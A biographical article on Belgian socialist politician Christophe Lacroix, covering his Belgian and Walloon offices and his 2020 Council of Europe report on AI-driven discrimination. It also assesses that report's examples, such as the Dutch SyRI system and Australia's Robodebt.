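# Christophe Lacroix, Belgian socialist politician and Council of Europe rapporteur on AI and discrimination

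## Political career in Belgium, from Wanze to the federal Chamber

Christophe Lacroix (born 1966) is a Belgian politician who sits in the federal Chamber of Representatives for the Parti Socialiste (PS), the social democratic party of French-speaking Belgium. Lacroix has also been a Walloon minister and mayor of Wanze, a municipality in the province of Liège. People who work on AI policy mostly know Lacroix for a 2020 report on discrimination caused by AI, written for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which led to the Assembly's Resolution 2343.

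### Belgian government and the Council of Europe

Belgium is a federal state. Its lowest level of government is the municipality, which has a council and a mayor (*bourgmestre*). Above the municipalities are ten provinces with modest powers. Three regions (Flanders, Wallonia and Brussels) pass their own laws on matters such as energy, housing, employment and public works, while three language communities pass laws on education and culture. Wallonia is the mainly French-speaking south. Its parliament, the Parlement de Wallonie, has 75 members who serve five-year terms and choose the regional government. The federal state is responsible for defence, justice and most of social security. Voters elect the 150 members of its Chamber of Representatives in eleven constituencies. The second house, the Senate, is much weaker.

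The main Belgian parties split along language lines decades ago, so the PS seeks votes in Wallonia and Brussels and leaves Flanders to its Flemish sister party, Vooruit.

Lacroix first entered the federal parliament through substitution and co-option. Belgian party lists include substitutes (*suppléants*) as well as ordinary candidates, and when a deputy resigns, the first substitute on the list takes the seat without a by-election. In the Senate, since a reform that took effect in 2014, fifty of the sixty members come from the regional and community parliaments, and the parties co-opt the other ten in proportion to their results in the Chamber election. A party can co-opt someone who holds no other parliamentary mandate.

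The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union and has more members. Governments take its decisions in the Committee of Ministers. Members of its Parliamentary Assembly (PACE, below "the Assembly") must also hold seats in their national parliaments.

### A substitute's seat, 2010 to 2014

At the federal election of June 2010, Lacroix became the PS's first substitute for the Liège constituency. The Chamber validated his credentials on 6 July 2010. On 25 October 2012, the PS deputy Guy Coëme resigned, and Lacroix took the oath in French the same day. According to the Chamber's record of the sitting, *Admission, vérification des pouvoirs et prestation de serment*, the only remaining check was whether he was still eligible to stand for election, which the Chamber treated as a pure formality.

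During this first term, the PS nominated him to replace Rachid Madrane, a party colleague, on the Benelux Interparliamentary Consultative Council, in which members of parliament from Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg advise their governments. The Chambre des représentants' *Conseil interparlementaire consultatif Benelux* records that he was the only candidate, so the Chamber's president declared him elected without a ballot.

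His term in the Chamber ended on 18 June 2014, after the elections of 25 May. OpenSanctions, a database of people who hold public office, next lists him as a co-opted senator for a term that began and ended in 2014. He cannot have held the seat for long, because he became a minister on 22 July.

### Walloon minister, 2014 to 2017

The regional election, held on the same day as the federal one, led to a coalition of the PS and the Christian democratic cdH. Paul Magnette of the PS headed it as minister-president, and Lacroix was one of seven other ministers. Piet's *De l'usage des programmes électoraux* compares the coalition's make-up with the parties' manifestos.

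His title was minister for the budget, the civil service and administrative simplification. The order by which the Gouvernement wallon (2014) divided the portfolios also made him responsible for finance and the treasury, the taxes that Belgium had transferred to the regions, the Region's own buildings, e-government and the administration's computer systems. His colleague Jean-Claude Marcourt was responsible for the digital economy, and Paul Furlan, the minister for local government, was responsible for energy and climate.

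Wallonia then took in about €12 billion a year and spent more than that. The initial budget for 2016 planned a deficit of €386 million under European accounting rules, but the Region expected to have to finance €983 million that year. Most of the gap has two causes. European rules leave out money that a government lends or invests in companies, here €357 million, and the budget assumed that ministries would leave €214 million of their appropriations unspent.

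The larger figure proved the better guide to the debt. *Regards sur la dette wallonne* (Winant, 2022), a presentation for the Institut Destrée, a Walloon research centre, gives year-end figures from the Court of Audit, which checks Belgium's public accounts. Direct debt is what the Region itself has borrowed, and indirect debt is what other bodies have borrowed but the Region has to count as its own.

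| Year end | Direct debt (€ million) | Indirect debt (€ million) | Sum (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7,897.5 | 12,612.7 | 20,510.2 |
| 2016 | 9,224.9 | 12,249.7 | 21,474.6 |
| 2017 | 9,805.8 | 11,625.0 | 21,430.8 |
| 2018 | 11,137.2 | 10,634.0 | 21,771.2 |
| 2019 | 12,616.0 | 10,558.0 | 23,174.0 |

Direct debt rose by €1.9 billion, or 24%, in the two years to the end of 2017. But the Region is responsible for both kinds of debt, so their sum is the fairer measure of Lacroix's record as budget minister. The total grew by €964 million in 2016 and hardly moved in 2017, a year he shared with a successor. Direct debt kept rising after he left, by €1.3 billion in 2018 and €1.5 billion in 2019. These figures provide little evidence that borrowing was peculiar to his time in office, and no evidence that he brought it under control. They also exclude the Walloon share of €4.8 billion in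 hospital debt, which Belgium's regions and communities had not yet divided when Winant wrote.

His last full budget, for 2017, shows his choices more clearly. *Budget 2017 de la Région wallonne* (2016), an analysis by CEPAG, an adult-education body of the socialist trade union FGTB, lists €93 million of new measures. They included €15.5 million for contracts to bring people into work, €15 million for access to housing and €11.5 million to help firms with their energy costs. The budget also contained about €244 million of measures to reduce the deficit. The biggest, at €89 million, was operations on the debt, and another €20 million came from a new estimate of how much money ministries would fail to spend. Together these two items made up some 45% of the deficit reduction, and neither obliged a minister to give up a programme. Updated plans for subsidised municipal investment brought in €23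 million. Savings in public agencies and in the administration's running costs, for which Lacroix was also responsible as civil service minister, came to €14 million. The consolidation was therefore mild, and a good part of it depended on financial management and forecasts.

The Walloon Region adopted the spending side of this budget by decree on 21 December 2016 and amended it on 12 July 2017, about two weeks before the government fell.

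On 27 April, the Gouvernement wallon (2017) revised the rules on which decisions officials may take without going to a minister, rules it had already amended nine times since 2009. As minister for both the civil service and the budget, Lacroix proposed the order and gave it budgetary consent. The outside financial check came from an inspector of finance, who had given an opinion six days earlier.

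#### Energy

Lacroix took on energy in a reshuffle at the start of 2017, after Furlan resigned over the Publifin affair, in which an inter-municipal company in Liège had paid local politicians for committee meetings that many of them did not attend. Pierre-Yves Dermagne took over local government, an appointment that the *Biography* on dermagne.belgium.be dates to 26 January 2017. It is less clear whether Lacroix also got climate. Only a short biography that he supplied to the OECD's network of parliamentarians adds "Climate" to his ministry. His title in an energy order of July 2017 ends with energy, but the rules of 2014 let a minister sign with only the part of the title that a text concerned, so the order does not quite rule climate out.

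With the energy portfolio, Lacroix inherited a long-standing surplus of green certificates. Wallonia supports renewable electricity by granting these certificates to producers, who sell them to electricity suppliers. Suppliers must hand in a quota every year, but the Region had granted far more certificates than they needed. The grid operator, Elia, had to buy the surplus at a guaranteed price, and consumers paid for it in their bills. In a text on the website of CWaPE, the Walloon energy regulator, Lacroix's predecessor cited estimates that put the imbalance at up to €600 million. To postpone the problem, he proposed that investors take over certificates from Elia between 2017 and 2021 and put them back on the market between 2022 and 2026, with the regional budget paying a fee for the service.

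The government approved a colleague's first draft of this plan on 24 November 2016, according to CWaPE's opinion on the text, two months before Lacroix became responsible for energy. As budget minister, he already had a stake in it because of the fee. The plan became law over the following months, mostly during his time in charge of energy. CWaPE delivered its opinion on the volume for the first year on 28 July 2017, the day he left office. On 31 August the Gouvernement wallon (2017) fixed that volume at 2,792,596 certificates, which a regional agency would hold for up to nine years. Jean-Luc Crucke, his liberal successor, signed the order. Lacroix was therefore responsible for the middle stage of the plan, but deserves neither credit nor blame for the idea.

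Lacroix was more clearly responsible for a decision on biomass. On 6 July, he signed an order (Gouvernement wallon, 2017) that set aside 650,000 green certificates a year for plants that make electricity from solid biomass, such as wood. Within that allotment, producers could receive a new coefficient for the rest of their support period. The coefficient is a multiplier that adjusts the number of certificates to a technology's costs. The order applied retroactively from 1 January. The ministry was still promising certificates to biomass producers while it looked for a way to store the surplus from earlier years.

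#### The fall of the Magnette government

On 19 June 2017 Benoît Lutgen, the president of the cdH, announced that his party would no longer govern with the PS. He blamed scandals around the PS, first at Publifin and then at Samusocial, a Brussels homelessness organisation whose directors had drawn fees for meetings. The cdH turned to the liberal Mouvement Réformateur (MR). Together they held 38 of the 75 seats in the Walloon Parliament, a majority of one, which let them replace the government mid-term without an election. Wallonie.be's *Liste des ministres wallons en charge de la recherche et de l'innovation* gives 28 July 2017 as the end of the Magnette government and the start of the one led by the liberal Willy Borsus. Crucke took over the budget and energy from Lacroix.

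### Wanze, the Senate and the Chamber since 2017

In 2017, Lacroix became mayor of Wanze and a co-opted senator for the second time. The Senate seat made him eligible for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) in Strasbourg, which he joined on 22 January 2018, according to *Mr Christophe LACROIX (Belgium, SOC)*, PACE's official list of his posts there. He stayed in the Senate until 2019, won a seat in the Chamber in that May's election with 17,094 personal votes, and took it up on 20 June.

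Lacroix has moved between levels of government a lot, though not unusually so for Belgium. In an analysis for the political research centre CRISP, Istasse (2024) describes such mobility as a feature of Belgian federalism, but adds that people tend to overestimate it.

Undated biographies of Lacroix can be unreliable. The one he gave the OECD describes him as a member of the Chamber, the current spokesman of the socialist group in the Senate and, since April 2022, general rapporteur on the rights of LGBTI people for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. But he had left the Senate three years before April 2022, and the Assembly's own list says he became rapporteur on 25 January 2022. Where the two disagree, the Assembly's list is the safer source because it gives an exact date for every post.

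Lacroix was mayor while he sat in the Chamber. In February 2023 he signed PACE's *Déclaration d'intérêts*, the form on which members of the Assembly disclose income and outside interests. He declared €99,603 net as a federal deputy and €62,047 as mayor, and stated that he paid all of his net income as mayor to the municipality and its public welfare centre. He also listed seats on the bodies that run the local police and rescue zones.

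Lacroix was certainly mayor in early 2023 and probably still is, although Belgium has held local elections since then, in October 2024. OpenSanctions still listed him as mayor in April 2026, with no end date, but this is weak evidence because the entry comes from Wikidata, which volunteers maintain.

According to the same declaration, Lacroix spent nine days in Colombia in October 2022 on a mission about corporate due diligence, the idea that a company should answer for abuses along its whole supply chain. The socialist group in the Chamber and the aid organisation Solidarité socialiste paid for the trip, and Lacroix paid the difference between economy and business class himself.

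At the federal election of 9 June 2024, the PS won 8.04% of the national vote and 16 of the 150 seats, according to the Chambre des représentants' *Résultats des élections fédérales du 9 juin 2024*. Lacroix stood third on its list in Liège and kept his seat. BRF, the public broadcaster of Belgium's German-speaking community, reported that he received 11,879 personal votes, 30.5% fewer than in 2019. Frédéric Daerden, who headed the list, lost 19% of his votes, but Sophie Thémont, who was second, gained 56%, so the party's losses alone do not explain Lacroix's.

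One of Lacroix's first bills in the new Chamber, *Proposition de loi visant à reconnaître le Fort de Huy* (Lacroix and Goffin, 2024), asked parliament to recognise the fort above Huy, a town neighbouring Wanze, as a national memorial. The Dutch built the fort between 1818 and 1823. From May 1940 to September 1944 the German army used it as a detention camp for more than 7,000 people, most of them political prisoners and hostages, some of whom it deported to concentration camps. Lacroix had put a written question about the fort to the defence minister in the previous term, and senators had sought the same recognition unsuccessfully in 2008.

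The bill's co-author, Philippe Goffin, belongs to the MR, the party that had pushed Lacroix out of the Walloon government seven years earlier. The bill has a single operative article, under which recognition would cost nothing and the fort would keep its current owner. The two men signed it on 6 September 2024, and the Chamber published it on 8 October.

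## How he became the Assembly's rapporteur on AI and discrimination

The idea for the 2020 report came from Damien Thiéry, a Belgian liberal, who proposed in January 2019 that the Parliamentary Assembly look into discrimination caused by AI. Lacroix was one of 23 colleagues who signed the proposal with him. Thiéry then almost certainly lost his seat in the Belgian parliament. In June, the Assembly's Committee on Equality and Non-Discrimination ("the Equality Committee") chose Lacroix as rapporteur, the member who prepares a report and its draft texts.

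The Assembly's committees write reports, each with short draft texts for the Assembly to vote on. The Assembly uses a resolution to state its own position and a recommendation to ask the Committee of Ministers to act. Neither binds states, and the Assembly cannot pass laws. The report on AI took 21 months from proposal to adoption.

| Step | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 22 January 2019 | Thiéry and 23 other members asked for a report |
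| Referral | 12 April 2019 | The motion went to the Equality Committee |
| Appointment | 25 June 2019 | The committee chose Lacroix as rapporteur |
| Hearings | 12 September and 4 December 2019 | Three outside experts spoke to the committee |
| Committee vote | 11 September 2020 | The committee adopted the draft texts |
| Adoption | 22 October 2020 | The Standing Committee, which acts for the Assembly between full sessions, adopted them |

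### His first committees

When Lacroix entered the Assembly in January 2018, he joined the Socialists, Democrats and Greens, one of its political groups made up of members from different national delegations. He spent his first 13 months on the Committee on Legal Affairs and Human Rights. According to PACE, he also sat on its sub-committee on crime and terrorism, and was an alternate on the sub-committee that monitors how states carry out judgments of the European Court of Human Rights.

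On 21 January 2019 he moved from the crime sub-committee to the Sub-Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights. His seats there and on the legal affairs committee ended on 28 February, and he joined the Equality Committee the next day. (He returned to the AI sub-committee in 2024.) There is no sign that he changed committees in order to write about AI. No committee had yet received Thiéry's motion, and Thiéry was still the obvious person to take it on.

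### Thiéry's motion

A motion for a resolution is a short text in which members ask the Assembly to take up a subject. In the motion *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence*, Thiéry, Bayr and colleagues (2019) argued that algorithms skew the information people receive online and reinforce sexist and racist stereotypes. They added that algorithms increasingly underlie decisions about people, for example in selection processes and the allocation of government resources, and that machine learning tends to reproduce existing discrimination because it works from existing data. They wanted the Assembly to identify the main risks and good practices, and to draw up concrete proposals for member states.

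Of the 24 signatories, 13 were liberals, nine were socialists and two were Christian democrats. They came from 13 countries, and four were Belgian. Lacroix had been on the AI sub-committee for one day when he signed, so his signature is weak evidence of a prior interest in the subject.

Thiéry had a stronger connection to the subject. *Declaration of interests (2018)* (Thiéry, 2018) lists his occupation as deputy in the Belgian Chamber for the MR. He was already the Equality Committee's rapporteur on discrimination in access to employment, and the committee went through the amendments to that report on 23 January 2019, the day after he tabled the motion on AI. On 24 January it chose him as its representative to the European Commission against Racism and Intolerance (ECRI), the Council of Europe's anti-racism body. The motion's first example of automated decisions is selection processes, so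 the idea may well have come from his work on hiring.

In *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence*, Lacroix (2020) kept the title of Thiéry's motion, its first sentence, that AI "is transforming the way we live", and its argument that biased data produce biased decisions. But Thiéry had asked only for proposals addressed to member states. The call for international standards and the accompanying recommendation to the Committee of Ministers came later.

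A motion cannot proceed until the Bureau, the Assembly's steering body, refers it to a committee. A committee that is keen on a subject may choose a rapporteur before the Bureau has decided. The Equality Committee did so in January 2019 for a report on sexism in parliaments, on condition that the Bureau sent it the motion, as PACE's *Carnet de bord* (2019), the log of the committee's January meetings, shows. For AI, the committee waited for the referral, which came on 12 April, at the end of the Assembly's spring session. In its newsletter on that session, the liberal group, ALDE-PACE, listed four motions by its members that had gone to committees. Two of them, Thiéry's and one by Béatrice Fresko-Rolfo of Monaco on so-called honour crimes, went to the Equality Committee.

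### Why Thiéry did not write the report

The Equality Committee appointed Lacroix rapporteur in Strasbourg on 25 June 2019. He declared that he had no conflict of interest, as rapporteurs do on appointment. PACE's *Carnet de bord* (2019) for the June meetings gives no reason for the choice and lists no other candidates.

Fresko-Rolfo made the same declaration that morning, as rapporteur on honour crimes. Unlike Thiéry, she had therefore been assigned the report she had asked for in her own motion.

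The most likely explanation is the Belgian election of 26 May. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Liste des membres de la Chambre et de leurs suppléants* (2019) lists Didier Reynders, Sophie Wilmès and Michel De Maegd as the MR's three deputies for Brussels. Thiéry is not among them or the party's nine substitutes there, and he does not appear on its lists for Hainaut or Liège either. The new Chamber first met on 20 June, five days before the committee chose its rapporteur.

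Thiéry had not yet left the Assembly, however. On the day of Lacroix's appointment, the committee also picked Thiéry to attend a conference in Paris on 26 and 27 September for ECRI's 25th anniversary. The Belgian delegation seems to have changed over just after that conference:

- Lacroix had been Thiéry's alternate on the Sub-Committee on the Rights of Minorities since March, and that role ended on 29 September. From 2 October he was the alternate of another Belgian, Darya Safai.
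- Olivier Destrebecq, an MR senator, left the Assembly on 29 September, according to PACE's *Mr Olivier DESTREBECQ (Belgium, ALDE)*.
- Andries Gryffroy rose from substitute to full representative on 30 September, according to PACE's *Mr Andries GRYFFROY (Belgium, ALDE)*.

If Thiéry had become rapporteur in June, he would have had about three months for a job that took Lacroix more than fourteen. That may be why the committee passed him over. This is an inference from the dates, since none of these records gives a reason, but it is consistent with all of them.

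The committee may also have been dividing reports among the political groups. Besides Lacroix, it appointed Frank Heinrich, a German Christian democrat, that morning to write about pornography and human rights. The liberals had Fresko-Rolfo's report, so a second liberal rapporteur might have upset the balance. But Thiéry's imminent departure would have been enough reason on its own.

It is harder to tell why the committee chose Lacroix over the other signatories. Many of them were busy. Maryvonne Blondin was working on violence in obstetric care, Petra Bayr on contraception, Manuel Tornare on the Crimean Tatars and Petra Stienen on gender in foreign policy, and Gabriela Heinrich was general rapporteur on racism. Lacroix had joined the committee only in March, and its June log lists no other report under his name. He had also just won a seat in the Chamber, so he could expect to stay in the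 Assembly long enough to finish. I can only guess that availability mattered more than expertise.

### What prepared him for the subject

His most relevant experience was being responsible for e-government as a Walloon minister, since much of the 2020 report is about how public authorities use automated systems. He had also encountered some human rights law during his year on the legal affairs committee.

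None of the posts Lacroix had held by 2019 was specifically about discrimination law or machine learning, and his few weeks on the AI sub-committee cannot have given him much expertise in AI.

He had to learn much of the subject while he worked on the report. In September 2019, the Equality Committee added him to its delegation to a meeting of the OECD's parliamentary network in Paris on 10 and 11 October. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, had adopted its own AI principles that May. The network's parliamentary group on AI held its first meeting on 26 February 2020, and Lacroix cites two presentations from that meeting.

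These presentations shaped the scope of his report. From one, by T. Evgeniou, he took the analogy that if human intelligence is experience plus learning, AI is large datasets plus machine learning. He cites the other, by J. Frankle, when arguing that rules should depend on what a system does and should cover automated decisions, particularly those that rely on machine learning. This approach let him avoid a legal definition of AI, which he feared would either be broad enough to include word processors or go out of date before parliaments could act on it.

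On 12 September 2019, the day of the first hearing, the Equality Committee also appointed him to write a report on alleged violations of the rights of LGBTI people in the Caucasus.

### The hearings

A rapporteur usually starts with an introductory note, continues with information notes and hearings, and then puts a draft report to the committee. Lacroix presented his introductory note in Paris on 12 September 2019. PACE's *Carnet de bord* (2019) for that day lists four other reports on the committee's agenda. The committee also heard two experts on AI: Alice Coucke, a senior machine learning scientist at the Paris company Snips, and Aydan Iyigüngör of the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights in Vienna.

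PACE's *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence*, an undated account of the hearing, summarises what they told the committee. Coucke described three ways bias gets into a system. Common datasets contain too few examples of some groups, so a system learns less about them. People who label the data, for example by marking applicants as suitable or unsuitable, pass on their own prejudices. And even accurate historical data reflect years of social inequality. She added that the people who build AI are not a diverse group. Lacroix later cited her presentation on this point when discussing why women and minorities leave technology companies.

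Iyigüngör suggested two ways to audit an algorithm for discrimination once it is in use. The first is to create test profiles, feed them to the system and compare the results. If two invented job applicants differ only in sex and the system rejects only the woman, the auditor has evidence of discrimination without having to read any code. The second is to work out which data contributed most to a result. This can expose a proxy, which is data that stands in for an unrecorded trait. For instance, a lender's system with no information on ethnic origin can still put an ethnic group at a disadvantage if postcodes weigh heavily in its decisions and ethnic groups live in different districts. The second method requires access to the system or its data, which companies are often unwilling to give. The participants agreed that audits require transparency, and that lawyers, statisticians, and social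 and computer scientists would have to work together on safeguards.

Lacroix had made up his mind about the main point by then, and the experts gave him evidence and detail to support it. He told the hearing that AI outside democratic regulation risked leading to more human rights violations and discrimination, and that he wanted to propose a basic international framework. Both statements are in the published report in nearly the same words.

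The second hearing took place on 4 December 2019, also in Paris. Lacroix presented an information note and Christiaan van Veen joined by video link, according to PACE's *Carnet de bord* (2019) for that meeting. Van Veen directed a project on the digital welfare state at New York University's law school and advised the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty. He used "digital welfare state" to mean public authorities' use of data and algorithms to decide who gets benefits, calculate the amounts and look for fraud.

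Van Veen probably influenced the report more than the other two experts. In a footnote, Lacroix credits him with the examples in the chapter on the public sector. One was SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. In a pilot project, the authorities matched the data of 63,000 people on low-income benefits with records of their water use, to find out who was really living alone. They found 42 cases of fraud, or 0.07%. Another was Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared annual tax data with fortnightly income and so produced false debts for people with irregular work. The chapter also has cases from Poland, Austria, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

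The footnote cannot cover the whole chapter, because Lacroix added later events, such as the dispute over British school grades in summer 2020. But he badly needed van Veen's examples, which were mainly European and concerned Council of Europe member governments. Most of his own examples from the private sector were American, as he acknowledged. In the same chapter, Lacroix proposed that governments notify parliament before they use such systems and record them in a public register.

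### The votes

On 11 September 2020, the Equality Committee unanimously adopted the draft resolution and draft recommendation. PACE's announcement of the vote, *Artificial intelligence*, highlighted the demands for national legislation and parliamentary oversight. The report, which appeared on 29 September, was one of seven on AI that Assembly committees had been preparing in parallel. Lacroix largely left policing, health care and employment to the other reports.

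The committee voted only on the two draft texts. The explanatory memorandum, which makes up most of the document and contains all the cases, is in Lacroix's name alone, so members could support his demands without endorsing his evidence.

The committee's calendar listed a full Assembly session in Strasbourg from 12 to 16 October 2020, but Lacroix's report went to the much smaller Standing Committee, probably because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The Standing Committee adopted both texts on 22 October, again unanimously, according to PACE's *Artificial intelligence*, and the resolution became Resolution 2343.

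Unanimity shows that the subject did not divide the parties, but it is weak evidence of commitment, because the texts did not bind governments or require anything of parliaments.

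## What his 2020 report argues and how its evidence has held up

Lacroix argues that automated decisions already discriminate, that victims can rarely prove it, and that parliaments should act without waiting for an agreed definition of AI. Most of this reasoning still holds, but the evidence is more uneven. Later findings went against two of his best-known business examples, the Apple Card and YouTube. His public-sector examples have held up better, although several show error or intrusion rather than discrimination.

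### How AI comes to discriminate

In his memorandum, Lacroix wants the law to regulate a system according to what it does. He is concerned with systems that choose between people or rank things. They affect who gets a job interview or a university place, how much benefit a claimant receives, and which news items a reader sees first. Some use machine learning, in which a computer derives its rules from past examples, and others follow rules a programmer wrote. He wants stricter rules for systems that could do more harm, ranging from voluntary charters for the least sensitive uses to binding law for the most sensitive.

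Much of the discrimination he describes begins with data. Amazon trained a recruiting tool on ten years of résumés and abandoned it in 2018 because it was biased by gender. Missing data can also lead to discrimination. Medical researchers long excluded women from trials, so systems trained on the results have less information about women's bodies. Forms that offer only "male" and "female" leave some intersex people out of the data, so nobody can measure how a system treats them.

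Many states refuse to record ethnicity, but an algorithm can infer it from proxies such as a postcode or search terms. Officials who want to measure discrimination also have to use proxies, such as country of birth, which miss minorities whose families have lived in the country for generations. A ban on recording ethnicity can therefore leave the discrimination in place and make it harder to detect.

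A system can also discriminate because of the objective its designers give it. Lacroix's example is Facebook's advertising. If white users click more often on advertisements for homes, a system that maximises clicks will show those advertisements to more white users. Facebook agreed in 2019 to stop advertisers from deliberately excluding groups. But Lacroix cites research in which its algorithm, without any such instruction, showed vacancies for taxi drivers and janitors to a higher proportion of minorities, and vacancies for secretaries to a higher proportion of women.

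In policing, the data and the objective can reinforce each other. Police who patrol mainly poor districts record more crime there, and a system trained on those records sends them back to the same districts.

His weakest argument is about design teams. He writes that a lack of diversity in technology companies "translates directly into discriminatory AI". But his figures are about careers, and show that women leave technology companies at mid-career twice as often as men. He also points to chatbots with subservient female characters and to online forms that suit only people with the simplest circumstances. The link is plausible, but he cites no comparison between systems built by mixed and homogeneous teams.

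The resulting discrimination is hard to detect because companies treat their algorithms as trade secrets, and sometimes even the designers cannot explain an outcome. A rejected applicant sees only one decision, but discrimination shows up in the pattern across many. A woman who never sees an advertisement for a well-paid job does not know she has anything to complain about.

### What he asked for and what the Assembly adopted

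Some of Lacroix's bolder ideas appear only in his memorandum and not in the texts that the Assembly adopted.

| Subject | In Resolution 2343 | Only in the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination law | Cover direct and indirect discrimination, and discrimination by association | Keep the list of protected grounds open |
| Burden of proof | No disproportionate burden on victims | Take the EU's shared burden of proof as a model |
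| Equality bodies | Full powers and enough resources to deal with AI and support individual cases | |
| Use by public authorities | Regular debates, notice to parliament before deployment, a public register | |
| Testing | Before release and regularly afterwards | |
| Alternatives to big companies | | Algorithms built by public authorities |
| New human rights | | Consider rights to human autonomy, to transparency and justification, to an overview of AI, and to moral integrity |

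Indirect discrimination matters most for AI. It occurs when a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification, as a postcode rule in lending might. Discrimination by association means treating people worse because of a real or supposed link to a protected group. An advertiser who excludes everyone interested in "hijab fashion" will exclude some people who are not Muslim, and Lacroix wants the law to protect them too.

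The EU's equality directives split the burden of proof. The claimant first has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side then has to prove that there was none. This suits opaque systems, because the party that controls the algorithm has to explain it. But the claimant still needs those first facts, so Lacroix wants stronger equality bodies, the public institutions that help victims of discrimination. They can collect many complaints and look for a pattern.

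Resolution 2343 is firmer with governments than with companies. In it, the Assembly "calls on" states to change their laws and on national parliaments to require notice and a register, but only "invites" public and private developers to test their systems before deployment. The resolution earlier describes regular testing after deployment as important, but the Assembly does not ask anyone in particular to do it.

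Lacroix was tentative about the ideas that stayed in the memorandum. He wrote that public authorities "could" build their own algorithms to counterbalance the commercial logic of big technology companies, and that it "would seem useful" to examine new rights. He did not say who would pay for public algorithms, or what a right to moral integrity would add to existing law.

In Recommendation 2183, the Assembly asked only that the Committee of Ministers take into account how seriously AI can affect equality when assessing whether an international legal framework is necessary and feasible. It did not ask the ministers to write a treaty, although the Council of Europe later produced one.

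### SyRI and the 42 frauds

The memorandum reports that the Dutch water-use check found 42 frauds among 63,000 people, or about one in 1,500.

Lacroix presents this as a pilot project of SyRI, the Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, but it was almost certainly an older project called Waterproof. According to The Hague District Court (2020), Waterproof began in 2005 and covered 65 municipalities, while SyRI received its legal basis only in 2014. Lacroix's source for the example, Christiaan van Veen, also wrote that the water project predated SyRI, in *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State* (2019), which his research centre, CHRGJ, published a month before he spoke to the committee. The figure is therefore not evidence of how well SyRI worked.

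Evidence on SyRI's results is thin and contradictory. In AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens*, the Dutch social affairs ministry reports results for a single project, in Capelle aan den IJssel. It produced 113 risk reports, and the authorities stopped or recovered €496,000 in benefits and allowances. But AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020) cites research by the newspaper *De Volkskrant* that found no SyRI project had detected new fraud.

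The 0.07% shows that the authorities intruded on a great many people to catch very few, which is a good argument about privacy and proportionality. It does not show that the check was inaccurate, because the 63,000 were everyone whose records the authorities compared, not just the people the comparison flagged. Half of the flags were right if it flagged 84 people, but only one in a hundred was right if it flagged 4,200.

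The figure also does not prove discrimination, because that requires a comparison between groups. If a check covered 10,000 honest claimants with an immigrant background and 10,000 without, and wrongly flagged 300 of the first group and 100 of the second, that threefold gap would be evidence of indirect discrimination whether the overall hit rate was 0.07% or 70%. Such gaps can have innocent causes. AlgorithmWatch notes that people may use little water because they live frugally, collect rainwater or have a broken meter, and these circumstances may be more common in some groups than in others.

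Lacroix had better evidence available. CHRGJ reported that, at the October 2019 court hearing, the state's lawyer conceded that the authorities chose neighbourhoods because more people there received benefits, usually without specific evidence of more fraud. Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, also describe a system aimed exclusively at so-called problem neighbourhoods. By contrast, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, comparable systems for finding tax fraud among people on middle and higher incomes met fierce opposition and soon disappeared.

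On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court struck down the SyRI legislation because it violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and did not rule that SyRI discriminated. They saw a risk that it would make links based on bias, such as bias about poverty or an immigrant background. They could not tell whether the safeguards were adequate because the state kept the risk model secret.

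Lacroix summarises the ruling a little too strongly when he writes that targeting poor neighbourhoods could amount to discrimination. The judges held that using SyRI in problem districts was not necessarily disproportionate. They were worried about the combination of large amounts of data with hidden risk profiles. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Zuiderveen Borgesius and Van Bekkum, 2021) also cautions that the ruling is limited to the circumstances of the case and has little bearing on fraud detection in general.

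The judgment does, however, strongly support Lacroix on opacity, since even a court could not find out how the system worked. It also exposes a gap in his remedy. Dutch law already required the government to announce each SyRI project in its official gazette, so a public register that lists systems without explaining how they work would not add much.

Evidence of discrimination against groups came later, from another Dutch system. Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank all its benefit recipients by risk and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, examined the model and found that it discriminated by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood. This supports Lacroix's claim about welfare systems far better than the water project does.

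Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system, Smart Check. The city consulted experts, ran bias tests and asked the people affected for their views, according to an article from the Pulitzer Center, an American funder of journalism. The model still proved biased in a live pilot in 2023, and the city dropped it. Lacroix was right to want testing after release as well as before, and it is a pity the Assembly did not make it a firm demand.

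### Robodebt

Robodebt, which the Australian government introduced in 2016, produced false debts because it spread a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights.

A hypothetical worker earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. The benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned. The worker claims it only in the fortnights with no earnings, truthfully reports no income, and correctly receives 600 dollars each time.

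The tax office has recorded a yearly income of 26,000 dollars for the worker, an average of 1,000 dollars a fortnight. On that income, the worker would have been entitled to only 100 dollars a fortnight. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of 500 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights without earnings and bills the worker 6,500 dollars, although the worker owes nothing.

To avoid the debt, people had to prove what they had earned, sometimes years earlier. Some never got the chance, because the notice went to an old address or they could not use the online portal. Lacroix rightly objects that the government had reversed the burden of proof.

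Later findings supported his account but showed that he had underestimated the scale. He mentioned attempts to claim back almost 600 million Australian dollars. In The Correspondent's *An algorithm was taken to court and it lost*, Terry Carney of the University of Sydney suggested that the government might have to repay as many as 300,000 alleged debts. The Federal Court of Australia, approving a settlement in 2021, found that about 433,000 people had been subject to unlawful debts totalling about 1.76 billion dollars. The government had collected 751 million dollars of this.

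In July 2023 a royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averaging had no basis in social security law. The commission also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Lacroix had mentioned such deaths only as reported cases.

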